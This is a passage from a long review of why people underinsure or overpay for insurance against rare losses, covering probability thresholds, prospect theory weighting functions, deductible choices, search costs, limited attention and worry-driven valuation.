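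This result seems to conflict with the urn game, in which about 80% refused insurance against a 1-in-1,000 loss, because the two experiments measured different things. The urn players had to decide whether to pay the full expected loss, while the Dutch homeowners counted as taking the risk seriously if they offered even €1. The expected loss at 1 in 10,000 was €6, so a homeowner who offered only €1 met that standard but would have refused a fair premium. The long list of positive amounts, with only one option for refusing, may also have encouraged small offers.

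People could undervalue small risks without ignoring them. In his foreword to the book by Kunreuther and colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow suggested that people's sensitivity falls too quickly as probabilities get smaller, which doesn't require a cut-off. A person who treated a 1% chance as 0.3% would refuse insurance at a fair premium but buy it at a large enough discount, while someone who ignored all risks below a threshold above 1% would refuse it at any price. Because both would refuse at a fair premium, that refusal alone doesn't show whether a person undervalues the risk or ignores it.

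A questionnaire that describes a flood and offers insurance makes homeowners think about floods, even if they never otherwise do, and this may lift the risk above their threshold. Slovic and colleagues made a similar point about their own games, in which participants already knew about the hazard and the insurance. So the Dutch results don't show that homeowners pay attention to 1-in-10,000 risks in everyday life. If asking about a risk can have this effect, researchers need evidence of what people do before anyone raises the subject.

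People who worried about flooding at their current home, or expected to regret being uninsured if a flood came, tended to start paying for insurance at lower probabilities. Education and income made no clear difference to these thresholds. The links with worry and regret became stronger when the researchers excluded the 46.4% of participants who had, at least once, offered more to insure against a less likely flood than against a more likely one. Still, the two feelings explained little of the variation in thresholds. The researchers asked about worry and regret after the insurance questions, so people's earlier answers may have influenced how they said they felt.

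A person's threshold was almost unrelated to the highest sum they offered across the nine decisions. This suggests that people may make separate decisions about whether to insure and how much to pay, as McClelland and colleagues proposed. But the result is not strong evidence about overpayment for unlikely losses, because most people presumably made their highest offers when a flood was very likely.

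Researchers can also ask people whether they use the rule. In 2015, Botzen and co-authors told respondents that some people consider the chance of a flood too low to be concerned about, and asked whether this applied to them. Those who said yes were less aware of flood risk and expected floods to be less likely and less damaging. Their answers may therefore have reflected their beliefs about floods more than a rule for making decisions.

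Robinson and Botzen's 2020 analysis comes closer to testing the rule, because it compares people's use of a threshold with the weight they gave to stated probabilities. People who used a threshold gave less weight to low flood probabilities. In *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk*, Robinson and Botzen (2019) examined worry, anticipated regret and the threshold of concern as possible influences on "probability neglect". They use the term to mean giving a small risk no weight, but it often means reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is.

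### What people pay above the threshold

A threshold can explain why someone pays nothing, but it doesn't determine how much they pay for risks above it. In the $40 auctions, for example, a student with a threshold of 0.5% would take the 1% risk seriously. If she followed the expected-utility benchmark, she would bid about 40 cents, but the most common bid was $1.

Different thresholds alone could explain why some people pay nothing and others pay a little more than the expected loss, but not why some bid several times the expected loss. Those bidders must also give a small probability too much weight once they notice it, or care about the loss for reasons that have little to do with its probability.

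## The view that small probabilities are given too much weight

People who bid several times the expected loss for insurance may be giving a small probability more weight than it deserves. This is a central idea in prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an alternative to expected-utility theory. The theory describes the weight a probability gets in a decision, so a person can know the correct probability and still give it too much weight when choosing.

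### The 1979 theory

Kahneman and Tversky used Russian roulette as an illustration. Most people forced to play would pay far more to remove the only bullet in the gun than to remove one of four, although either change cuts the chance of being shot by one in six. Removing the only bullet seems to count for more because it eliminates the risk.

Their experiments showed a similar effect near certainty. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) recounts one in which 95 people chose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain sum. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the larger prize. Under expected-utility theory, dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change anyone's preference. Decision weights can explain the reversal if they fall by a larger proportion between 100%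 and 80% than between 25% and 20%.

Kahneman and Tversky drew a curve of decision weights that lies above the true probability when it is small and below it when it is moderate or high. The curve stops short of probabilities of zero and one. They argued that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities, so very unlikely events are "either ignored or overweighted".

In their theory, a person first edits a choice to simplify it and then evaluates what is left. Editing may discard an extremely unlikely event altogether. If the person keeps the event, its weight can't fall below some minimum, so they overweight it. The 1979 theory therefore allows for both people who bid nothing because they discarded the loss and people who bid too much because they kept it. But it doesn't predict this split in demand, because it doesn't specify who will discard a loss or how unlikely the loss must be.

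### Why the 1992 version predicts only overweighting

The original 1979 theory applied the curve to each probability separately, which can make a better gamble look worse. Suppose one gamble has a 1% chance of losing $100, and another has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 and a 0.5% chance of losing $99. The second is better because the chance of a loss is the same and the loss may be $1 smaller. Suppose also that a probability of 1% has a weight of 0.040 and a probability of 0.5% has a weight of 0.025. The losses in the second gamble then have a total weight of 0.050, so it looks worse than the first. To rule out such results, the theory needed the assumption that people notice and reject obviously inferior options while editing.

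Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, solved the problem by using a method that the economist John Quiggin had proposed ten years earlier. They applied the curve to the probability of losing at least a given amount. In the example, losing $100 still has a weight of 0.025. The weight on losing $99 is the weight on losing at least $99 minus the weight on losing more than $99, which is 0.040 − 0.025 = 0.015. The total is now 0.040, the same as for the first gamble, so the second gamble looks slightly better, as it should.

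The new method used a weighting function that starts at zero and rises with every increase in probability, however small, so it gives some weight to any loss that could happen. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami therefore argue that Tversky and Kahneman had to give up the editing stage, and with it the explanation of why people ignore some risks. But Tversky and Kahneman kept a first stage in which people frame the choice, and they still wrote that very small probabilities could be "neglected altogether". Their formula does not represent this neglect.

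For losses, the formula for the decision weight is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

where δ is 0.69. A value below 1 makes w(p) larger than p when p is small. The pain of losing x dollars is 2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before, and the 2.25 means that losses hurt more than equal gains please.

These numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley. A computer asked them to choose between a gamble and each of seven certain amounts, then repeated the question with a narrower range of amounts. The gamble's value was the midpoint between the closest accepted and rejected amounts. The students received $25 whatever they chose, so they could not lose their own money.

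### The price of avoiding a 1% chance of losing $40

The formula gives a specific price for the insurance in the $40 auctions. At p = 0.01, the numerator is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.0417, and the denominator is about 1.051, so a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.0397, or almost 4%.

The highest acceptable premium, P, hurts exactly as much as the weighted loss:

2.25 × P^0.88 = 0.0397 × 2.25 × 40^0.88.

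The 2.25 cancels because the premium and the $40 are both losses. Solving for P gives 40 × 0.0397^(1/0.88), or about $1.02, compared with a fair premium of 40 cents. If people felt each dollar lost equally, P would be $1.59. Because each additional dollar lost hurts less, people are more willing to gamble and will pay less for insurance, but the extra weight on the small probability still keeps P above the fair premium.

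The formula predicts bids of about 2.6 times the expected loss at any stake. That is close to the most common bid to avoid the $40 loss, which was $1, and to the average bid to avoid the $4 loss, which was 2.5 times the expected loss. But that average combined many bids of zero with others well above it, so few students bid close to what the formula predicts for the $4 loss.

A probability of 1% is also outside the range of 5% to 95% for which Tversky and Kahneman claimed the formula fits reasonably well. In their experiment, the median price to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200 was $3, and to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400 it was $14, whereas the formula gives about $5 and $10. Under the formula, doubling the loss should double the price, but the median price more than quadrupled. These medians may not be very reliable, since the values that students gave to the same gamble in different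 sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55.

The students also differed from one another. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, eight of the 25 never preferred the gamble to a sure loss equal to the gamble's average loss, but three usually did. Those three would generally have turned down insurance at a fair premium.

The formula becomes harder to defend as losses become rarer. It implies that people will pay up to 4.4 times the expected loss at a probability of 1 in 1,000, 7.3 times at 1 in 10,000 and about 20 times at 1 in a million, with no upper limit. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) showed that the usual weighting functions imply that people would insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair premium. But in the urn game run by Slovic and colleagues, only about 20% of participants paid a fair premium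 to cover the 1-in-1,000 loss. Even in Theil's version, which found the most demand for covering that loss, about 40% refused.

### A curve that falls away near zero

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Composite Prospect Theory*, proposed to repair the theory by building the editing stage into the curve itself. They started from a function that the economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 1998:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

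If α is below 1, the function overweights small probabilities, as Tversky and Kahneman's does. If α is above 1, it underweights them, and its ratio to the true probability shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. al-Nowaihi and Dhami joined three pieces of this kind into what they call the composite Prelec function:

- for the smallest probabilities, exp(−β₀(−ln p)^α₀), with α₀ above 1;
- for the middle range, exp(−β(−ln p)^α), with α below 1;
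- for probabilities near certainty, exp(−β₁(−ln p)^α₁), with α₁ above 1.

The top piece makes people treat nearly certain events as certain, so it doesn't matter for rare losses. The other two make people overweight small probabilities but give tiny ones hardly any weight.

Suppose, for illustration, that the middle piece has α = 0.65 and β = 1 and the lowest has α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 0.0736. The two pieces meet where (−ln p)^0.65 = 0.0736 × (−ln p)^2, which is at a probability of 1 in 1,000. On the lowest piece, the weight equals the true probability where 0.0736 × (−ln p)^2 = −ln p, so −ln p = 1/0.0736, or about 13.59, and the probability is about 1.26 in a million. Below that probability, the person underweights the risk.

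| Probability of the loss | Weight ÷ probability, 1992 formula | Weight ÷ probability, composite example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.4 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 19 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 72 | 0.79 |
| 1 in 10 million | 148 | 0.05 |

As a loss becomes less likely, someone with this composite curve would stop buying insurance slightly before the weight drops below the probability. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 for losses, they would refuse a fair premium for any loss less likely than about 6.4 in a million.

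*The Behavioral Economics of Insurance* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) uses the function to explain why take-up drops sharply below some probability even when the expected loss stays the same. The function can explain this only with suitable parameter values. With the values in the example above, almost everyone would buy fair insurance against a 1-in-1,000 loss. To match the urn game, the curve would have to turn down at a probability at least a hundred times higher than 6.4 in a million. Because the curve can turn down almost anywhere, it can be made to fit most results after the fact, so the explanation needs independent evidence of where people's curves turn down.

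al-Nowaihi and Dhami look for such evidence outside insurance, in the behaviour of drivers who run red lights. The economist Avner Bar-Ilan calculated from Israeli data that running a light saves a minute at most. The risk of death alone should deter a risk-neutral driver who counts dying as a loss of 69.4 days or more, which implies a chance of death of roughly 1 in 100,000 each time. al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that these drivers ignore the risk or seriously underweight it. But drivers may run red lights because they believe they are more skilful than average, or because they have looked and seen an empty road. That would be a matter of belief, and a weighting curve is not needed to explain it. If weighting is the cause, the curve has to turn down above 1 in 100,000, since the example in the table gives that risk almost six times its proper weight.

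### One curve and two kinds of bidder

A single curve, even a composite one, gives each probability one weight. It could explain why the same person ignores a 1-in-10-million risk and overpays to cover a 1-in-1,000 risk. But in the auctions run by McClelland and colleagues, some students bid nothing and others bid several times the expected loss when all of them faced the same 1% risk. Weighting can explain that difference only if the curve varies from person to person.

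Differences between people's curves do not easily explain two separate peaks in the bids. In the example, probability has to fall a thousandfold for the ratio of weight to probability to fall from 19 to 0.05. If everyone's curve sloped this gently but turned down at a different probability, bids at 1% would be spread between zero and several times the expected loss. Two peaks would require either a much steeper drop or two distinct groups of people to begin with.

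al-Nowaihi and Dhami suggest that there are two groups. Some people attend mainly to the probability of a loss and ignore it if it is too unlikely, while for others the size of the loss matters more. The composite curve describes only the first group, which they think is the larger. This would produce a split, but the split comes from the assumption that there are two groups and not from the curve. It also leaves open what decides who belongs to which, and the evidence on their relative size is mixed. Most participants refused to insure against the rarest loss in the urn game, but only a minority of the bids in the auctions were zero.

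### What policyholders pay for a lower deductible

Researchers can estimate decision weights from insurance records, which show what people do with their own money. Customers usually choose among several deductibles, and a lower one costs more. In home-insurance data that the economist Justin Sydnor published in 2010, customers with a $500 deductible paid about $100 a year more than they would have with a $1,000 deductible. The lower deductible saves them at most $500 on a claim, so it pays for itself on average only if the yearly chance of a claim is at least 20%, and the real chance was far lower.

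Ordinary risk aversion could explain such choices only if it were extreme. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues studied 4,170 American households that had bought both car and home insurance from the same company, to separate the effect of risk aversion from that of distorted probabilities. They knew every combination of premium and deductible the company had offered each household, and used the company's claims records to estimate how likely each household was to claim.

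Their method depends on customers having more than two deductibles to choose from. Suppose a household would pay a certain amount to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. Either risk aversion from diminishing marginal utility or an inflated probability could explain that amount, but they predict different amounts for a further reduction from $500 to $250. Diminishing marginal utility matters more for larger losses, so it makes the first reduction worth disproportionately more than the second. An inflated probability raises the value of both reductions by roughly the same factor.

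Barseghyan and colleagues found that distorted probabilities generally affected choices more than risk aversion did. Households chose as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance were 11% and a 10% chance were 16%. At a 2% chance of a claim, a $500 lower deductible saves $10 a year on average, but these households would value it at about $40 even if they were not risk averse.

The 1992 formula, fitted to 25 students who had nothing at stake, gives weights of about 6%, 11% and 17% for the same three probabilities. This strongly supports overweighting in this range. However, the estimated curve differs in shape from the usual formulas. It adds about six percentage points throughout the range, and Barseghyan and colleagues note that it looks more like the curve drawn in 1979, which stays above zero even as the probability approaches zero.

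They also tested two theories that don't involve probability weighting. One assumes that people feel losses relative to what they expected, and the other that people dislike disappointing outcomes. Each can make people act as if probabilities were distorted, but neither could produce the estimated distortions by itself.

However, the records do not include what the households believed. Some might have thought a 2% chance of a claim was really 8%, and Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such a mistake from probability weighting with their data.

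The evidence also comes from fairly common events. The average household had about a 2.1% chance of a comprehensive car claim (for losses such as theft), 6.9% for a collision claim and 8.4% for a home claim. A 1% annual flood risk is at the edge of this range, and a 1-in-10,000 risk is far below it. Every household in the sample had bought insurance, so the estimates don't cover people who go without it. Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin (2023) examined several kinds of insurance decision and concluded that probability weighting can predict demand better or worse than expected-utility theory, depending on the decision.

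### Insurance that might not pay

Surveys about imperfect insurance give another kind of evidence. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full cover, when the fair premium was $625. The researchers then offered the students the same policy, but with a 1% chance that it would not pay after a fire.

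That defect leaves the owner with a 1-in-20,000 chance of bearing the whole loss, which costs $6.25 a year on average. Someone with $300,000 of wealth and logarithmic utility should want a discount of about $8. Yet people wanted more than 20% off the premium, or more than $140 on a $700 policy.

Wakker and colleagues attribute this to probability weighting. The 1992 formula gives a chance of 1 in 20,000 more than 20 times its proper weight, so even a remote chance of not being paid noticeably lowers the policy's value. The formula correctly predicts a discount, but with the 1992 numbers it is only about 5%. Explaining the other 15 points would require a larger distortion or some further reason to dislike the policy, such as distrust of an insurer that admits it may not pay.

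The formula fits the price of the ordinary policy even less well. With the 1992 numbers, it predicts that the students would pay about $1,890 for full cover, three times the fair premium. Their median answer was only 12% above the fair premium, less than the roughly $807 that even the household with logarithmic utility would pay. The survey therefore gives little sign of overweighting for ordinary insurance, although it supports overweighting for policies that might fail.

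People still dislike unreliable insurance when they have money at stake. In *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (2020), 181 participants stated what they would pay for policies with different chances of default. Their median price fell from €54 for a policy certain to pay to €29 for one with a 3% chance of default, although the fair premium fell only from €40 to €38.80. A drop of almost half is too large to attribute to the weight people give a small probability without further evidence. People may treat "certain to pay" as a separate quality that a policy either has or lacks.

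### Weighting or confusion

Some economists now doubt that prospect theory's probability-weighting curve describes an attitude to risk. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber argue in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023) that people are often unsure what a gamble is worth to them and move their answers towards a middling value. This makes them value unlikely outcomes more and likely ones less, the pattern that prospect theory attributes to decision weights. In their experiments, people who said they were less sure of their answers responded less to changes in probability.

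Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested a similar idea by removing the risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is a complicated way of describing $2.50. They valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, overvaluing those with small percentages and undervaluing those with large ones. People who showed this pattern most strongly with mirrors also tended to show it most strongly with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much apparent probability weighting comes from the difficulty of working out what something is worth.

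Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues replied in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* that most participants had been confused. Three-quarters had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and their answers produced the similarity between lotteries and mirrors. They also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* that the effect disappears only if one excludes everyone who made a mistake and also looks at the median. Among the remaining quarter, the average valuations of mirrors still show the pattern.

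The large gap between the average and the median suggests that a minority of this group misvalued the mirrors badly while most got them roughly right. This shows that complexity can produce the same pattern as probability weighting, but not that it accounts for most of that pattern. In a shorter response, Oprea denied that the experiment rejects prospect theory, which has always described how people choose rather than explained why.

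For insurance, the dispute affects how to interpret overpayment more than whether it happens. If people bid $1 to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents because they can't work out a better answer, they are making a mistake, and help with the arithmetic should reduce it. If they bid $1 because a 1% chance of losing $40 weighs on them that much, the same help may change nothing. Ten rounds of practice alone did not lower the positive bids in the $4 auctions. Uncertainty that pulls answers towards a middling value should raise what people will pay to avoid a 1% risk, so it doesn't explain why some students bid zero.

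## The view that finding out about a small risk is not worth the effort

A household may ignore a rare loss because finding out about it would take more effort than the expected benefit justifies. Learning the chance of a flood, getting quotes and comparing policies all take time. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that this effort can stop people from buying insurance even if they maximise expected utility and insurers offer good terms. On this view, people give their beliefs about a risk the right weight but have too little reason to check whether those beliefs are correct.

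### Ignoring, searching or buying at once

In their 2001 draft, Kunreuther and Pauly imagine someone who knows how much they could lose and that insurance exists, but doesn't know the probability of the loss or the premium. They can learn both for a fixed cost, S. This gives them three options:

- ignore insurance and learn nothing;
- pay S, learn the probability and the premiums, and then decide;
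- buy at once from an insurer picked at random, whatever it charges.

To value a search, the person considers every combination of probability and premium that they think possible. For each, they work out the best amount of cover and the expected utility of having it, after subtracting the search cost S from their wealth. They then average these utilities, giving more weight to the combinations they think more likely. They should search only if this average is higher than both the expected utility of ignoring insurance and that of buying at once.

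If the person would otherwise go without insurance, and the sums are small compared with their wealth, this is close to a simpler condition:

q × B > S,

where q is the chance of finding a policy worth buying and B is how much more that policy is worth to them than it costs.

The household with $300,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 should pay up to $1,214 for full cover. A policy at the fair premium of $1,000 would leave it $214 a year better off. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of finding such a policy, and otherwise expects to find nothing worth buying, an inquiry is worth 0.1 × $214, or about $21 a year. The household could easily value an evening spent on phone calls at more than that.

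| Probability of the loss | Yearly value of an inquiry, $100,000 loss | Yearly value of an inquiry, $250,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $21 | $283 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.16 | $28.70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.22 | $2.87 |

If an inquiry cost $5 a year, the household would look into the $100,000 loss only if its probability were above about 1 in 430. Search costs therefore create a threshold that depends on the size of the possible loss, unlike a fixed threshold of concern. For the $250,000 loss, the threshold falls to about 1 in 5,750.

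How much a household values an inquiry depends on the probability of loss it believes beforehand. If it feels sure that the chance of the $100,000 loss is 1 in 10,000, it will value an inquiry at 22 cents, so it won't make one and will never discover that the chance is really 1 in 100.

Not looking into a small risk can seem more sensible than it is when people weigh the effort against only one year's benefit. A household may need to search only once to find a policy that protects it for years. If a search takes $60 worth of time and the benefit is worth $30 a year, the search isn't worthwhile for one year's cover, but it is if the answer stays useful for three years.

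Some people could also skip most of the search by estimating the risk from the premium. If an insurer charges 1.3 cents per dollar of cover and the loading is 30%, the probability of a loss must be 1%. Kunreuther and Pauly argue that a risk-averse person who thinks insurers are efficient and not very profitable should feel confident buying at the market price. To explain why so many people still don't buy, they suggest that people expect to be overcharged, and that a long sales pitch adds to the suspicion because it implies a large commission. They cite a study of Californians who were not poor but had no health insurance, which found that few had searched for a policy and that the group tended to greatly overestimate premiums.

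The model also assumes that people know they can buy insurance, but many don't. Kunreuther and Pauly (2005), in *Insurance Decision-Making and Market Behavior*, report that 60% of the uninsured homeowners in the 1970s survey did not know they could insure their house against flood or earthquake damage. This may help explain why so few people buy policies even when they are subsidized, since a homeowner who never asks for a price won't learn that it has fallen.

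Some people could overpay because they buy insurance without first looking into the risk, but a lack of information can't excuse every bad purchase. Kunreuther and Pauly mention a five-year protection plan that costs $300 for a camcorder selling for as little as $180. A buyer can see that replacing the camcorder would be cheaper than buying the plan, even without knowing how often camcorders break.

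### Models of limited attention

Rational inattention, which Christopher Sims proposed in 2003, is a more general model of attention. It assumes that people can gather as much or as little information as they like, but that more precise information is more costly. According to *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), a person's attention in this model depends, for given beliefs, only on the differences in payoffs divided by the cost of information. People therefore attend to decisions where a mistake would cause a large loss.

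Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what this implies for choices between separate options. Suppose the household sees a 10% chance that a policy is worth $214 more than its price and a 90% chance that it is worth $100 less. Information costs c dollars per bit, the amount someone gains by learning the result of a fair coin toss. The household should not look at the policy at all if

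0.1 × 2^(214/c) + 0.9 × 2^(−100/c) ≤ 1,

which is true when c is about $82 or more.

If information costs $60 a bit, learning for certain whether the policy is good would cost about $28, more than the $21 it is worth. But the household should still take a quick look, after which it would buy a good policy about 44% of the time and a bad one about 2% of the time. Kunreuther and Pauly assume a fixed search cost, which rules out such a quick look.

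Engh (2025) describes in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* how, when information takes a lot of effort to get, choices move towards what a person would do regardless of the circumstances. Someone who expects most policies to be a bad deal would then buy nothing. In real markets, imperfect information could also lead a few people to think a risk is much higher than it is and pay too much for insurance. But imperfect information doesn't explain high bids from students who have just watched someone count the chips.

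Xavier Gabaix's model of sparse attention, published in 2014, has people simplify a decision before they make it. In its basic version, each feature of the decision gets a share of its proper weight equal to

m = max(0, 1 − κ/Λ),

where Λ measures how much the feature matters to the decision and κ is the cost of thinking about it. If Λ is twice κ, the feature gets half its proper weight. If Λ is less than κ, it gets none. Someone who starts by assuming that there will be no flood will therefore undervalue a small flood risk or round it to zero. Because m can't exceed 1, they will never exaggerate it. Sparse attention can produce the zero bids but not the high ones.

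According to salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012, people focus on the outcome in which their options contrast most, whether or not this helps them decide. This can raise or lower the weight they give a loss. In one version, the contrast for a loss of L dollars and a premium of P is (L − P)/(L + P + 0.1) if the loss happens and P/(P + 0.1) if it doesn't. The outcome with less contrast then keeps only 70% of its weight relative to the other.

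For a 1% chance of losing $40 and a premium of 57 cents, the contrast is about 0.97 if the loss happens and 0.85 if it doesn't. The loss stands out more, so its weight rises from 1% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.7 × 0.99), or about 1.42%. Someone who values every dollar equally would therefore pay up to 57 cents to insure against an expected loss of 40 cents. But for a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a premium of $1,000, paying the premium when no loss happens stands out more than the loss. The weight of the loss falls to about 0.7%, and the same person would pay only about $700. This reversal depends on keeping the constant at 0.1 dollars when the stakes are thousands of times larger.

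Salience theory can therefore explain why one person overpays for some kinds of insurance and undervalues others. It explains the two peaks in the auctions less well. With these numbers, nobody would bid more than about 1.43 times the expected loss, and nobody would bid zero. The contrast also depends only on the sums of money, so students facing the same loss should bid alike. Two peaks would require a much stronger distortion, and the loss would have to stand out to some students and the wasted premium to others.

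Limited mental resources could push people towards either peak. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that someone with too little memory for a complicated world may do best to ignore some possibilities to learn more about others, which would produce zeros. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018) argues that someone who can consider only a few outcomes should give extreme ones extra attention however rare they are, which would produce high bids.

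### Whether people ask how likely a loss is

If people weigh the effort of getting information against its benefits, they should ask about probabilities when asking is easy and the stakes are high. In *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, Huber, Wider and Huber (1997) gave some participants a short description of a realistic decision and let them ask questions. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues report in *High Stakes Decision Making* (2002) that only 22% of them asked about probabilities. Another group received exact probabilities, but fewer than 20% mentioned them when describing their thinking. Participants were more interested in new options, ways to control the risk and plans for the worst case.

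The experiment had only 32 participants, so 22% is at most about seven people. Later research with the same method suggests that the figure depends heavily on the decision. *Tracing the Decision Maker* (2005), a doctoral thesis from the University of Fribourg, reports that people asked for probabilities often in gambles, rarely or never in management and economic tasks, and more often than that in a medical one. According to the thesis, *Probabilistic set-up and the search for probability information in quasi-naturalistic decision tasks* (Huber and Macho, 2001) found that people did not estimate the missing probabilities from experience, which could have explained why they didn't ask.

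Williamson, Ranyard and Cuthbert (2000), in *Risk Management in Everyday Insurance Decisions*, used a similar method to study insurance. They analysed interviews with 95 people who imagined buying a washing machine and a second-hand car, then decided whether to take out extended warranties. An interviewer answered any questions. More than 70% asked what the warranty cost, but only 18% asked directly about the washing machine's reliability and 5% about the car's. About a fifth asked nothing about the warranties, and nearly all of that group declined them.

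These people did care whether the car would last. More than half asked how many previous owners it had had, and 36% asked about its service history. They wanted clues about the risk more than a figure for it. Some relied on habit, which takes even less effort. One said of electrical goods, "I always take extended warranties".

This evidence supports the claim that people decide without knowing the probability, but it doesn't show that the effort of finding out is the reason. Asking the interviewer took almost no effort. Breakdowns weren't rare either, since people typically put the chance of the car breaking down within three years at about 40%. If people don't ask even about likely events, the low value of learning about rare ones can't be the whole explanation.

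People may also gain little from knowing a probability because they don't know what to make of it. Kunreuther and Pauly describe an experiment in which participants judged the safety of a fictitious chemical plant and were given the risk of dying in a car accident for comparison. Their judgments were similar whether the plant's risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Someone who would react the same way to all three has no reason to find out which is correct.

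### When the probability is free

Students in the auctions run by McClelland and colleagues needed no effort to find out the probability of a loss, yet many still bid zero. The effort of finding out therefore can't explain those bids, and Kunreuther and Pauly themselves attribute them to people treating the probability as zero.

However, using a known probability still takes effort. A student must work out what it is worth to avoid a 1% chance of losing $4. Her expected loss is only 4 cents, so she may decide that the calculation is not worth the trouble and simply bid zero.

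If students bid zero because finding out about the risk wasn't worth the effort, larger stakes should have reduced the share of zero bids. With $40 at stake, expected losses added up to $20 over 50 rounds, and a student could use one calculation for all of them. The zero bids persisted, which counts against this explanation. But a bid near the expected loss rarely won a policy in that experiment, so calculating carefully may still have seemed pointless.

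In Robinson and Botzen's Dutch survey, most homeowners offered to pay something for flood insurance once they knew the probability of a flood. This is some support for the idea that free information helps, but just being asked about floods could have had the same effect.

An ambiguous probability is harder to evaluate than an exact one, so if effort were the main cause of zeros, ambiguity should produce more of them. Schade and colleagues found that it produced fewer. Williamson and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1995 study by Robin Hogarth and Kunreuther, in which people who knew neither the probability nor the cost of a repair were more likely to buy a warranty than people who had exact figures. Both results are the opposite of what the effort explanation predicts, although people who lack a probability may assume a high one, and this could outweigh any effect of effort.

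People avoiding effort could also bid high if they relied on a rough guess, much like the unsure people in Enke and Graeber's account. Someone who treats every small risk as about 5% would bid 20 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $4, which is five times the expected loss. But avoiding effort doesn't explain why other people bid zero.

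## The view that worry and vivid images set the price

Someone who pictures a disaster may pay a lot to insure against it because the image is frightening, while someone who never pictures it pays nothing. In 2001, George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch called this kind of account "risk as feelings". They argued that people assess a risk partly by its probability, but also feel fear or worry, which depends more on how vividly they imagine the outcome. When the assessment and the feeling conflict, people often act on the feeling.

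Fear may respond so little to probability because the mental image of a disaster stays the same however likely the disaster is. A passenger who imagines a plane crash imagines the same crash whether its chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Worry should therefore jump as soon as a loss becomes possible, then rise only slowly as the loss becomes more likely. If worry determines what people will pay for insurance, they will overpay most, relative to the expected loss, to cover the least likely of the losses they picture.

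In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) uses the title phrase to mean paying too little attention to how likely an outcome is because of how good or bad it would be. He distinguishes this from the availability heuristic, judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who relies on availability considers how likely a hijacking is and may get the wrong answer, while someone who neglects probability barely considers it and may even hold a correct belief that has little influence on the decision. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

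Sunstein describes experiments in which volunteers waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly before a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference. However, feelings don't always determine what people will pay. In another study he cites, people stated the most they would pay for risky investments and rated how worried they would be. Their prices varied with the probability of a loss, although their worry barely changed. The view that worry sets the price should therefore be limited to outcomes that upset people enough to stop them calculating.

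### Paying more to cover terrorism than to cover everything

In a 1993 study of hypothetical insurance purchases, Johnson and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay for flight insurance. People offered more for a policy that covered death from terrorist acts than others offered for one that covered death from any cause.

The broader policy is always worth at least as much as the terrorism policy, because it pays out whenever the terrorism policy does and also after a mechanical failure or a pilot's mistake. Suppose a traveller thinks the chance of dying on a flight is 1 in a million from terrorism and 3 in a million from everything else. With $100,000 of cover, the expected payout is 10 cents for the terrorism policy and 40 cents for the broader one. If the traveller becomes more afraid of terrorism and raises that estimate, both expected payouts rise by the same amount.

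Risk aversion can't explain why people would offer more for insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. Prospect theory's decision weights can't explain it either, because they never fall as the probability rises. People who offer more for the narrower policy must either judge death from terrorism to be more likely than death from any cause, or be responding to something other than the size and probability of the payout.

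In *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Fox describes a parallel result from the same research. People would pay more for a policy that covered hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for one that covered them "for any reason". Fox attributes this to beliefs about how likely a hospital stay is. The words "disease or accident" help people recall past illnesses and injuries, and people judge an event more likely when they can recall more examples of it.

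Sunstein attributes the flight result to feelings, arguing that the word "terrorism" evokes images of disaster that crowd out thoughts about probability. Fox's explanation seems to fit the hospital policies better, since "any disease or accident" is hardly more frightening than "any reason". It might also explain the flight result, because "terrorist acts" could remind people of real attacks, while "all possible causes" reminds them of nothing in particular.

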